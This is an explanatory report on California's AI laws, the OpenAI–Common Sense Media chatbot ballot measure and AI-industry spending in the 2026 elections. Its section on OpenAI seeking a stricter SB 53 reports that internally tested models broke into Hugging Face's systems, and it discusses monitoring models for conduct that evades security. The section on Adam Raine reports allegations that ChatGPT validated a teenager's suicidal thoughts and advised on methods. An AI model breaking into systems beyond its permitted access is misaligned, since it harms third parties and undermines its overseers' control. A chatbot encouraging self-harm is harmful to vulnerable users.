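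The committee's list for SB 53 has 56 entries in favour, about a dozen of them from groups that speak for children, parents, girls or young people. SB 1047 had a different range of supporters. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' list, which included more than 120 employees of frontier AI companies, the National Organization for Women and the Latino Community Foundation. More than 120 actors and producers also signed a letter for the bill, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*.

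Some supporters of SB 53 may have cared less about catastrophic risk than about CalCompute, a plan in the bill for a publicly owned computing cluster. The bill gave unions three of the 14 seats on the body planning the cluster, and it made the University of California, which also supported the bill, the preferred site. Teri Olle, who directs Economic Security California Action, used her time at a committee hearing to discuss the cluster, according to a CalMatters transcript. Bills often include benefits for potential allies, but this benefit makes union support weaker evidence that workers worried about biological weapons or loss of control.

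### Encode as a bridge

Encode is probably the group that most connects advocacy on child safety with advocacy on frontier risk. The youth-led group co-sponsored SB 1047, under its old name Encode Justice, and later SB 53. It has also worked on sexual deepfakes and backed California's chatbot bills for children. OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025, while the Legislature was considering SB 53.

Encode's record is good evidence against crowding out inside organisations, because its small staff had to choose what to work on and did not give up one subject to take on the other. There is less evidence that Encode drew others from one subject to the other. ParentsTogether Action supported both frontier bills, but it may have come to them through Economic Security California Action, through Wiener's office or on its own. The committee's list for SB 53 names Encode three times, as "Encode", "Encode Ai Corporation"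 and "Encode Justice", which is one reason not to measure a coalition by counting names.

Encode also argued for SB 53 in the same terms as the bill's other advocates. Testifying for the group, Adam Billen told legislators that the final text matched the recommendations of Newsom's working group more closely and would protect both public safety and innovation. He did not mention deepfake victims in that part of his testimony. Encode therefore seems to have linked deepfakes and frontier rules mainly through its staff and its contacts with legislators, and less through victims' stories.

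### Two vetoes and the bills beside them

Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is the decision that best fits crowding out. Linklaters counted 17 other AI bills that he signed that season, on subjects including deepfakes and the protection of children and workers. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), he presented more than a dozen new laws on "specific, known risks" as the product of expert work rooted in science and fact, and wrote that SB 1047 was not based on that kind of evidence.

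These laws helped Newsom politically because they made it harder to accuse him of inaction on AI. But a governor can sign any number of bills, so signing a law on deepfakes did not stop him from signing SB 1047. His main objections were to the bill itself. He thought it could give the public a "false sense of security" by ignoring smaller models, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and he then set up the working group that led to SB 53.

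A year later, Governor Newsom had to decide on both SB 53 and AB 1064, a strict bill on companion chatbots for children. On 22 September 2025, nearly 70 organisations were urging him to sign AB 1064, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support* (2025). He signed SB 53 a week later. In October he vetoed AB 1064 and signed SB 243, a milder chatbot law.

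In both years the governor rejected the bill that would have restricted what companies could offer and accepted others that asked less of them. The burden on AI companies therefore predicts his decisions better than the type of victim does. But four decisions are too few to prove a rule, and he may have had a separate reason for each.

California's Legislature also seems to have had time for both subjects. The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in 2024. In 2025 the Assembly committee held an extra hearing on SB 53's final amendments on 11 September, in the last days of the session, and the full Assembly passed the bill the next day with only seven votes against. In New York, legislators put safeguards for AI companions into the state budget in the spring of 2025 and still passed the RAISE Act in June.

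On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for organisations that independently check AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. From 2029, only people on the register may audit whether a company's internal controls comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Newsom signed Adam's Law on 10 September.

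Because Adam's Law requires independent audits and SB 53 does not, the first auditors under the new rules may be checking chatbots for children. California would then have trained auditors if it ever restored audits for frontier models. OpenAI supported both auditing bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create California-specific rules while international standards were still developing.

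### OpenAI asks for a stricter SB 53

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, but the incident did not trigger SB 53. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get around another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law, according to *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026).

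SB 53 did not cover the incident because of how it defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. In 2025, legislators narrowed some of these categories to cases where harm had occurred, to satisfy opponents.

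SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. The June 2024 text required a report within 72 hours when a model acted on its own, or when technical controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The developer could still have argued that one break-in did not raise that risk. OpenAI was now asking for oversight during development, a central feature of the bill it had opposed two years earlier.

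Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a less generous explanation for the change. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, told him that large companies could absorb the cost of new security rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If Kimura is right, OpenAI would be something like a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. How much it gained would depend on which companies the new duties covered. If the duties applied only above SB 53's revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt, and the cost would fall on OpenAI and its largest rivals. Kimura's suspicion would have more support if the duties extended to every frontier developer.

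OpenAI may also have publicly supported regulation to reassure officials and investors after an embarrassing failure, or to help bring about a national law. According to Kim, it had begun to argue that states should adopt core safety standards first, as a basis for that law. On the day Newsom signed the auditing laws, the company asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" requirements. It could therefore support a stronger SB 53 and still want a single federal standard eventually.

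The request does not appear to have changed the law by early December 2026. OpenAI made it ten days before the Legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left very little time to draft and debate an amendment. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), which summarizes the AI laws Newsom signed at the end of September, does not mention an extension of SB 53 to models in training. A new Legislature was due to convene on 7 December, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so a new governor would probably have to sign any bill.

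### A company as the victim

The incident gave frontier risk a named victim and an event that had already happened, both of which it had lacked. It quickly changed what some people said. OpenAI reversed its position on SB 53 within weeks, and Newsom referred to "recent incidents" when he signed the auditing laws, although he did not say which ones. Kingdon's account would predict this quick reaction to a striking event.

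The break-in had a smaller effect on legislation. Both auditing bills dated from 2025, so it can at most have helped them pass. OpenAI's own proposal, the only one aimed directly at the gap in SB 53, seems to have made no progress that session. Child-safety bills also often fail, as AB 1064 did, but its supporters came back the next year with a stronger coalition and a family that wanted a law. No comparable group of victims formed around the break-in.

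Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. It is an AI company with its own staff and lawyers, nobody was physically hurt, and few voters would picture themselves in its place. Under Schneider and Ingram's theory, it would not be among the dependents whom politicians like to be seen protecting. The company responsible for the incident made the most prominent request for a new rule. In the child-safety cases, by contrast, parents and victims asked for rules that companies often resisted. This may explain why OpenAI's proposal concentrated on monitoring and security, while a victim-led campaign might have asked for a right to sue.

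Legislators also sometimes acted on a risk before it had harmed anyone. On 30 September Newsom signed AB 1864, which requires companies that make genetic material to verify their customers and check what they ship. The law addresses one route to an engineered pandemic, but it regulates gene-synthesis suppliers and does not add to the duties of AI developers.

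## OpenAI, Common Sense Media and California's chatbot law for children

While California settled its rules on frontier models, its legislators were also arguing with companies and campaigners about chatbots for children. In 2025, OpenAI's lobbyists opposed a strict bill on these chatbots, sponsored by Common Sense Media. In January 2026, the two organizations agreed on a milder ballot measure. Other child-safety groups objected, and the two put the measure on hold. In September, Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law, which OpenAI supported.

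Much of the law's wording comes from the ballot measure. Common Sense Media had given up a lot in its agreement with OpenAI, but legislators and groups outside the agreement restored some of it, including families' right to sue.

### Adam Raine and the two bills of 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after several months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and advised him on methods. *Companion chatbots* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law, reproduces some of the messages in their complaint. After the lawsuit, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', switch off features such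 as memory, and be notified if the system detected acute distress.

The analysis lists other young people whose families blame chatbots, including 13-year-old Juliana Peralta in Colorado and Sewell Setzer, whose mother had testified to the Senate. Both had used Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. About half of American teenagers say they use companion chatbots, and 11 per cent use them every day.

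AGORA dates the proposal for AB 1064 to 20 February 2025, about two months before Adam died. The Legislature passed it and a second chatbot bill, SB 243, on the same day in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025).

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, was the milder of the two. A company that offers a companion chatbot must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. According to the trade association TechNet, early versions also required outside audits, which legislators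 removed after industry objected.

AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of, for example, encouraging self-harm or violence, or having sexually explicit exchanges. The attorney general could have sought up to $25,000 per violation and parents could have sued, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025). Legislators had already narrowed the bill with amendments on 5 September, which removed limits on training AI with children's information, protection for whistleblowers, and rules for AI products other than companion chatbots (California Legislature, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act*, 2025).

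Newsom signed SB 243 in October and vetoed AB 1064, warning that it might unintentionally amount to a "total ban" on minors using these products. The objection had some force because the bill's test was what a chatbot might do, and determined users can coax a general chatbot into almost anything. A cautious company might therefore have shut out everyone under 18. Supporters would have accepted that for chatbots designed as romantic partners, but it is harder to defend for an assistant that teenagers mostly use for homework.

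### Two ballot measures become one

Common Sense Media did not wait for the new bill that Newsom had promised. On 22 October, about a week after the veto, its chief executive, James Steyer, filed a ballot measure that reused much of AB 1064's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. Californians can vote directly on a proposed law if its supporters collect enough signatures, in this case 546,651.

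The measure went further than the vetoed bill. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), the official analysis for voters, describes a ban on offering children any AI product that posed an "unacceptable risk", including chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour. The state would have certified auditors and kept a public database of their findings. Families could have claimed $5,000 per violation, up to $1 million per child, or three times their actual damages, whichever was greater. The measure would also have banned smartphones during school time. It would have removed SB 243's exclusions for voice assistants and video game chatbots, and so covered toys and games that SB 243 left out.

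OpenAI filed a competing measure on 5 December. It largely repeated SB 243, and critics called it a manipulative attempt to block stronger protections, CalMatters reported. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more "yes" votes would prevail. A voter who wanted to protect children might reasonably have voted for both, and OpenAI's would have cancelled the other if it had received slightly more votes.

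The two organisations announced on 9 January 2026 that they would merge their ballot measures. Steyer said in the announcement by Common Sense Media (2026) that they would work together rather than "confuse voters with competing measures", and that his organisation would pursue every route, "from the legislature to the ballot". In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*, he cited polling that showed overwhelming support among voters of every party for stronger protections. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building trust was important for the "societal license to be able to operate". OpenAI was facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions at the time.

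Steyer probably accepted a compromise because OpenAI could outspend him, although his polling could have been a reason to refuse. In 2020, companies such as Uber and DoorDash had spent $200 million on a successful California ballot measure about gig work. OpenAI gave up little by dropping its own measure, but this was valuable to Common Sense Media because it removed the risk of a defeat.

Common Sense Media described itself as the author of the merged text, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The law firm Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk filed it as an amendment to initiative 25-0036, whereas Common Sense Media's own measure was 25-0025. The merged text therefore seems to have replaced OpenAI's filing. The firm is also listed as the contact for the campaign committee that OpenAI sponsored.

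### Objections from outside the deal

On 4 February eight organisations sent the chairs of four legislative committees a detailed critique, signed by Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026). The signatories included Tech Oversight California, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Their main objections were:

- **A narrow idea of harm.** The measure defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. The required risk assessments would concentrate on this, leaving out emotional harm.
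- **Weak enforcement.** Only the attorney general could enforce the new duties, and most penalties would stop at $1,000 per violation.
- **Restricted lawsuits.** Families could not sue under the new duties, and the groups thought that the text might also prevent class actions under other laws.
- **Difficult amendments.** Changing the law later would need two-thirds of both houses of the Legislature, and any change would have to further the measure's purposes.

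The text supports the first two complaints and the fourth. The complaint about class actions is less certain. Under the clause, the attorney general's powers do not stop a child "acting in an individual capacity" from suing under other state laws. That does not ban class actions, but a company's lawyers could argue that it implies a ban. Families could still have sued under SB 243's original sections.

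Some of the groups' other claims were wrong or doubtful. They wrote that a company would have to warn parents only if it determined that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the filed text required a warning for "a material risk" of it. They also wrote that OpenAI, as a non-profit, was probably exempt from the privacy rules. That looks unlikely, because OpenAI's state filing lists its operating company as a limited liability company that is 99 per cent owned by another, whose members include Microsoft.

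Senator Padilla welcomed the merger but thought the Legislature should handle the subject. He also objected that the measure would amend the state constitution. The measure was an ordinary statute, though the two-thirds rule created much the same difficulty.

John Bennett, who directs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), also complained in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* that Steyer had negotiated alone with OpenAI and left out groups that had been lobbying together. He said campaigners usually start with a very strong proposal and bargain from it, so this one perplexed him. Common Sense Media did not answer the specific objections but replied that the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law, whether voters or legislators passed it.

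Common Sense Media met the critics in February, and the partners then put the measure on hold and turned to the Legislature, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. In mid-March a larger coalition wrote to OpenAI demanding that it withdraw the measure completely. The coalition wrote, "A company with this record does not get to write the rules," according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), which signed the letter. It noted that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over suicides or psychiatric hospitalisations. OpenAI could still have used the measure as a threat while it was only on hold.

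### What the filing disclosed and the emails left out

The campaign for the measure had its own organisation, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. On 22 January, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president for global policy, signed the company's *Statement of Members* (2026), a form California requires for campaign finance. It lists a committee called "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety", a name that looks cut short. Anyone who found the form would have known that OpenAI sponsored the committee.

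The coalition told child-safety groups much less in its February emails, which described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. This account comes from the San Francisco Standard, as summarised by Mysterium VPN, a software vendor with its own reasons to oppose age checks. According to the same account, three OpenAI lawyers formed the committee on 8 January and the coalition launched publicly on 17 March.

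According to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily…*, the Standard described the coalition as "entirely funded" by OpenAI. The company had pledged $10 million to promote the measure, but it is unclear how much of that reached the coalition. In March the coalition asked groups to endorse a list of policy priorities that the Standard called vague but fairly uncontroversial. At least two groups withdrew when they learned of OpenAI's funding. One unnamed non-profit leader said the discovery gave them "a very grimy feeling".

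Common Sense Media did support the measure, so the emails' description was incomplete but not strictly false. But a group deciding whether to endorse a campaign needs to know that it is funded by a company the proposed rules would regulate. Some coverage had the relationship backwards. NBC Bay Area reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*.

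OpenAI did not respond to Gizmodo's request for comment. Its earlier demands make the omission harder to excuse. When OpenAI sought information about the backers of groups that criticised it, The Decoder quoted O'Leary, the executive who signed the coalition's state filing, as saying the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations".

Gizmodo also pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads a company that sells age verification, which would make him a bootlegger in Yandle's sense. The measure provides little support for this, because it did not require companies to buy age checks. OpenAI could have used its own age estimates or free signals from phones and app stores.

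### The Legislature rewrites the deal

Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks wrote the new legislation, SB 1119. The alliance's ballot measure never reached voters, but it influenced the law. SB 1119 kept much of the measure's structure, including risk assessments, a crisis procedure, parental controls and a public way to report incidents, along with some of its wording. Both texts restrict chatbots that ask children for gifts or purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship".

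By July 2026, CITED, Children Now, Encode and Common Sense Media were all listed as supporters of the bill, although Children Now and Encode wanted it to be stronger. The trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. A group led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the term "severe psychological harm" almost impossible to interpret, and the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said audits would burden small firms most.

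Legislators changed the final text in response to both sides. Two campaign groups and a teachers' union had asked for a ban on simulated intimacy or affection, and legislators added bans on expressing romantic interest in a child and on encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. They also required notifications to be off by default at all hours, instead of only at night and during school. For industry, they made audits less frequent, removed punitive damages and replaced the ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies with a ban on excessive praise or flattery.

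Legislators also relaxed the rules on memory, a chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones. Companies must normally keep memory off for children unless a parent agrees, but they may turn it on by default for users aged 16 and 17 if they have effective safeguards. In a letter supporting the bill, OpenAI (2026) called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers and praised legislators for preserving responsible uses of it and for recognising that "AI is not social media".

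Forlini (2026) reported in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that O'Leary had worked with the three authors and that, according to people familiar with the talks, they sometimes became heated. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI had an interest in sharing responsibility for the result, and Forlini's sources did not identify the contested clauses, so outsiders cannot tell what each company won.

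Anthropic's success is the exception. Forlini reports that it negotiated an exemption from the bill because it does not allow users under 18. The enacted text of Adam's Law only partly exempts companies that bar children. They avoid the risk assessments, design rules and audits, but must still check users' ages and publish a description of how they do so, and prosecutors can fine them if they don't.

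The exemption is reasonable for a company that really keeps children out, since it has no child users to protect with parental controls. It also applies to other companies that exclude minors, as Character.AI said it would do after the lawsuits. But it gives companies a reason to exclude teenagers instead of making a safer product for them, a mild version of the outcome Newsom feared from AB 1064.

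The Legislature passed the bill on 31 August, by 64 votes to 4 in the Assembly and without opposition in the Senate. The Raines called it "a serious and much needed step forward", according to the California Senate. Newsom signed it ten days later.

### Four texts, clause by clause

| | AB 1064, vetoed in October 2025 | Common Sense Media's measure, autumn 2025 | Merged measure, January 2026 | Adam's Law, September 2026 |
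|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks | Company must reasonably determine that a user is not a child before allowing use of a restricted chatbot | None in the official analysis | Company estimates age, or uses a signal from the device or app store; protective settings if it cannot tell | Company relies mainly on the age signal from the device or app store, or gives every user the main child protections |
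| Banned features | No companion chatbot for children if it is foreseeably capable of listed harmful conduct | No AI product for children that poses an "unacceptable risk" | Reasonable steps against harmful content; romantic role-play only if sexually explicit or damaging to real relationships | Reasonable measures against 14 kinds of conduct, including any romantic interest; daily use limited to two hours unless a parent changes it |
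| Audits | None | Independent auditors certified by the state; summaries in a public database | Every year; full reports confidential, summaries public | First by 2029, then every two years; full reports confidential, summaries public |
| Families' right to sue | Yes | Yes, with at least $5,000 per violation up to a limit, or triple damages | Not over the new duties | Yes, for actual harm from breaches of the main safety duties |
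| Public enforcement | Up to $25,000 per violation | $25,000 per violation | Attorney general only; up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information | Several kinds of public prosecutor; up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one |

Common Sense Media made its largest concessions on enforcement. The merger cut the ordinary penalty from $25,000 to $1,000 and removed the right to sue over the new duties. It also dropped the ban on products that pose an unacceptable risk, the school smartphone rules and the coverage of video games and voice assistants. In return, Common Sense Media gained OpenAI's money, an end to the rival measure, and a duty to estimate users' ages, which the official analysis does not list in the organisation's original proposal.

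Adam's Law restored the right to sue, raised the penalties and extended the definition of harm to include severe psychological harm. These changes closely match the February critique. The critics probably influenced them, but Bauer-Kahan had written a right to sue into AB 1064 before the critique, so she might have insisted on one anyway. The Legislature can also change the law by an ordinary majority, because voters did not enact it.

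The law did not restore everything Common Sense Media had given up. Companies can still offer children a chatbot that is capable of harmful conduct, as long as they take reasonable measures to prevent it. Testing a company's precautions instead of its product's capabilities answers Newsom's objection to AB 1064 and may be the main reason he could sign the new bill. Families can recover their actual damages but not the fixed sums or triple damages in the original measure. Video games and voice assistants largely remain outside the rules because the law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot.

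In a few respects the merged measure was stricter than Adam's Law, which replaced it. It required annual audits for companies of every size, whereas until 2032 Adam's Law exempts those with less than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have given researchers access to anonymised audit data. If a linked child was at material risk of severe harm, the company would normally have had to tell a parent. Under Adam's Law, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm can connect the child directly to a crisis helpline instead of telling a parent. The company must still try to notify a parent if it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed or died because of its chatbot conversations.

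Adam's Law replaces SB 243's special duties toward known minors, such as the break reminders, with its own rules. The old duties would usually end on 1 January, when new Californian laws tend to take effect, but most of the replacement rules start on 1 July 2027. On the text alone, companies seem to have no specific duty to send those reminders for the six months in between. The general procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts remains in force throughout.

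### Frontier proposals on the same ballot route

The four texts all covered children's use of AI products or children's data, and none contained a rule on frontier models. No published draft of the merger or of Adam's Law shows a frontier clause that was later removed. The closest example is the whistleblower protection that legislators cut from AB 1064 in September 2025, but that same month they passed SB 53, which protects employees who report catastrophic risks.

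There were separate proposals on frontier AI. On 1 December 2025 Alexander Oldham filed two ballot measures, one of which would have created an AI Safety Commission. The commission could have licensed AI companies, refused to let them expand their systems' capabilities and required them to be able to shut those systems down, according to Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative*. A third measure, from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity, would have let a state board reverse OpenAI's conversion from a non-profit. OpenAI had obvious reasons to oppose these measures, and its deal with Common Sense Media included none of them.

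The merged measure's final clause was the only route by which this alliance could directly have removed a frontier rule. If another measure "relating to the same subject" appeared on the same ballot and both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect. This most naturally meant other measures on children and chatbots. But a company could have argued that the subject was AI regulation, and that a popular children's measure had therefore cancelled a less popular measure for a commission on catastrophic risk. Nobody tested the argument, because the merged measure never reached the ballot.

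Another possibility is that OpenAI supported a children's law to gain goodwill and avoid frontier regulation. Lehane's remark about trust would fit that motive, and in 2025 he wrote in favour of a national approach that would have blocked state laws of both kinds. But in August 2026, a week before its letter supporting Adam's Law, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which would be odd for a company trying to avoid frontier regulation.

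The ballot dispute also took up campaigners' time. Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Children's Advocacy Institute had all supported SB 53 in 2025, but in early 2026 they were divided over a chatbot measure. This could have weakened a joint campaign for stricter frontier rules, but there is no sign that any of them dropped such a campaign to join the dispute. The new audit rules connect chatbot and frontier regulation. Legislators wrote two versions of the audit section in Adam's Law, and which one applies depends on whether AB 1405 becomes law. That bill would create a state register of auditors that is not limited to child safety.

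## Company and donor money in AI advocacy and the 2026 US elections

AI investors, companies and their critics spent far more on the congressional elections of 3 November 2026 than the $10 million OpenAI pledged for its Californian ballot measure on chatbots. Two networks of political committees led the spending. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which Anthropic helps to fund, wants stricter rules for AI developers.

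Public First ran advertisements about children's safety in its first campaign, although neither network began with that as its main cause. Many advertisements from both networks did not mention AI.

### Two networks and their donors

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it reports its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A "social welfare" non-profit usually does not have to name its donors and can pass money on to super PACs. Each network uses both, as the writer Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed shows.

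| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive Dario Amodei |
| Committee that backs Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Committee that backs Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Non-profit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |

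Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. It had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The venture capitalists Andreessen and Horowitz had given $25 million each, and the Brockmans $12.5 million each. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the total from these donors and Andreessen and Horowitz's firm at $125 million. That figure probably includes pledges, because Citation Needed later counted $80.8 million for the whole network. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

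Public First Action announced in June that it had raised $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had given it $20 million in February and gave another $20 million in July. In a statement on the second gift, Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action may not use either gift to influence elections. Public First Action sent about $24 million to its three super PACs, by Koltai's figures. That money could all have come from other donors, so there is no sign that it broke the condition. But a gift for policy work also frees up other money for campaigns.

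Anthropic's statement is good evidence of the company's own priorities, but weaker evidence of what Public First Action would do with its other money. The statement covers software vulnerabilities, independent testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and chip export controls. It does not mention children.

Meta was a smaller spender in the federal races. An unsigned tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), attributed $1.9 million of spending to Meta by 22 June, against $26.3 million for Leading the Future and $18.9 million for Public First. The tracker may have missed some spending on state races, which committees generally report to the states. Meta funded super PACs in Texas and California and, with Google, backed another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*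 (Chenoweth, 2026) found that super PACs on both sides of the debate were also active in state races.

### Money for children's and parents' campaigns

Much of the money for child-protection work comes from companies that its campaigns affect. The Internet Watch Foundation in Britain relies heavily on its member internet companies, and OpenAI paid for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. A company may pay because it cares about the work, because it wants a respected partner, or both, and we cannot tell which from the amount alone. Comparing successive drafts of a proposal can at least show what a partner gave up. Common Sense Media, for example, gave up families' right to sue.

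Donors worried about extreme risks have similar reasons to seek allies among parents and religious groups. Curi describes Coefficient Giving, a philanthropy with close ties to AI executives, as a long-standing funder of AI safety groups. The Future of Life Institute has offered grants for religious projects on the race to build highly capable AI. The offer shows that the institute wanted religious allies, but not that any faith campaign depended on its money.

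An American charity's tax return lists the larger grants it makes to other organisations, but the public copy usually leaves out the names of its own donors. Grants are therefore easier to trace through the giver's return than the recipient's. Returns also appear long after the year they cover, so grants from 2026 may not be visible until late 2027.

A grant shows that a donor thought a group's work was worth funding, but to show that the money changed the group's priorities, we would need to know what the group was doing beforehand. If a parents' group endorsed a frontier AI bill and received a grant a year later, the grant cannot explain the endorsement, though the hope of getting one might have influenced it. Even if the grant came first, it may only have let the group do more of what it already wanted.

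### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which analyses FEC records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or more than 40 per cent of what the two networks spent on all the primaries.

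According to Sledge, Leading the Future followed the model of Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024 Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars punishing candidates who wanted stricter rules and rewarding those who might help the industry. A network like this hopes other politicians will notice and stay quiet. Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network defeated Bores without getting a friendlier member of Congress.

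The spending also prompted donations from the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving money to candidates because he feared that a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence politicians. According to an analysis shared with Curi, AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on elections.

Leading the Future became more cautious after the primaries. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Five days before the vote, only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, by Sledge's count. Observers told Sledge that the industry had underestimated public anger about data centres and jobs.

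### What the advertisements talked about

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and another that called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise ran advertisements for both supporters and opponents of Trump.

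None of these advertisements mentioned AI. Wieder wrote in the *Los Angeles Times* that their text was so generic that AI might have written it. Leaving AI out was a sensible way to win votes, since many voters in both parties distrust it. The networks' total spending is therefore a poor measure of how much attention they drew to any AI risk, including those from chatbots and biological weapons.

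Public First used AI themes in its first campaign, early in 2026. The Spokesman-Review reported that its advertisements for Marsha Blackburn, a candidate for governor of Tennessee, would focus on her work for children's online safety, and that those for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska would promote limits on selling AI chips to countries such as China. Public First Action also sent candidates a questionnaire on transparency, protecting children and the effects of AI on work, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

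Public First, which Anthropic funded mainly over the risks of advanced models, campaigned for Blackburn on her record on children. She had also helped to defeat the moratorium, so the group had good reason to support her even if it cared only about frontier laws. Her record on children was probably the easiest part to explain in a short advertisement. The campaign rewarded a politician for one cause in the hope of help with another, which is close to support building. The evidence for support building would be stronger if Blackburn had then taken up frontier rules herself.

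Public First Action later announced a $15 million project to support Republicans who had backed AI safeguards, including Senator Josh Hawley, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans*. Hawley wrote the GUARD Act on companion chatbots and a bill on testing advanced models, so money spent on him helped an ally on both subjects.

Critics of the industry's super PACs also invoked children. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the big technology companies, accused Leading the Future and its affiliates of paying for influencers' posts without disclosing it. It also rejected the idea that families must choose between national security and protection for their children. In its advertising library, *Elections 2026* (2026), it listed jobs, children's safety, the environment and civil rights as what the companies were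 putting at risk, but did not include catastrophic harm.

### Results

| Candidate | Contest | Network's position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, Democrat | New York 12th district, primary | Public First for, Leading the Future against | Lost |
| Darline Graham, Republican | South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future for | Lost |
| Aaron Flint, Republican | Montana 1st district | Leading the Future for | Lost |
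| Laurie Buckhout, Republican | North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future for | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | Florida 25th district | Leading the Future for | Won |
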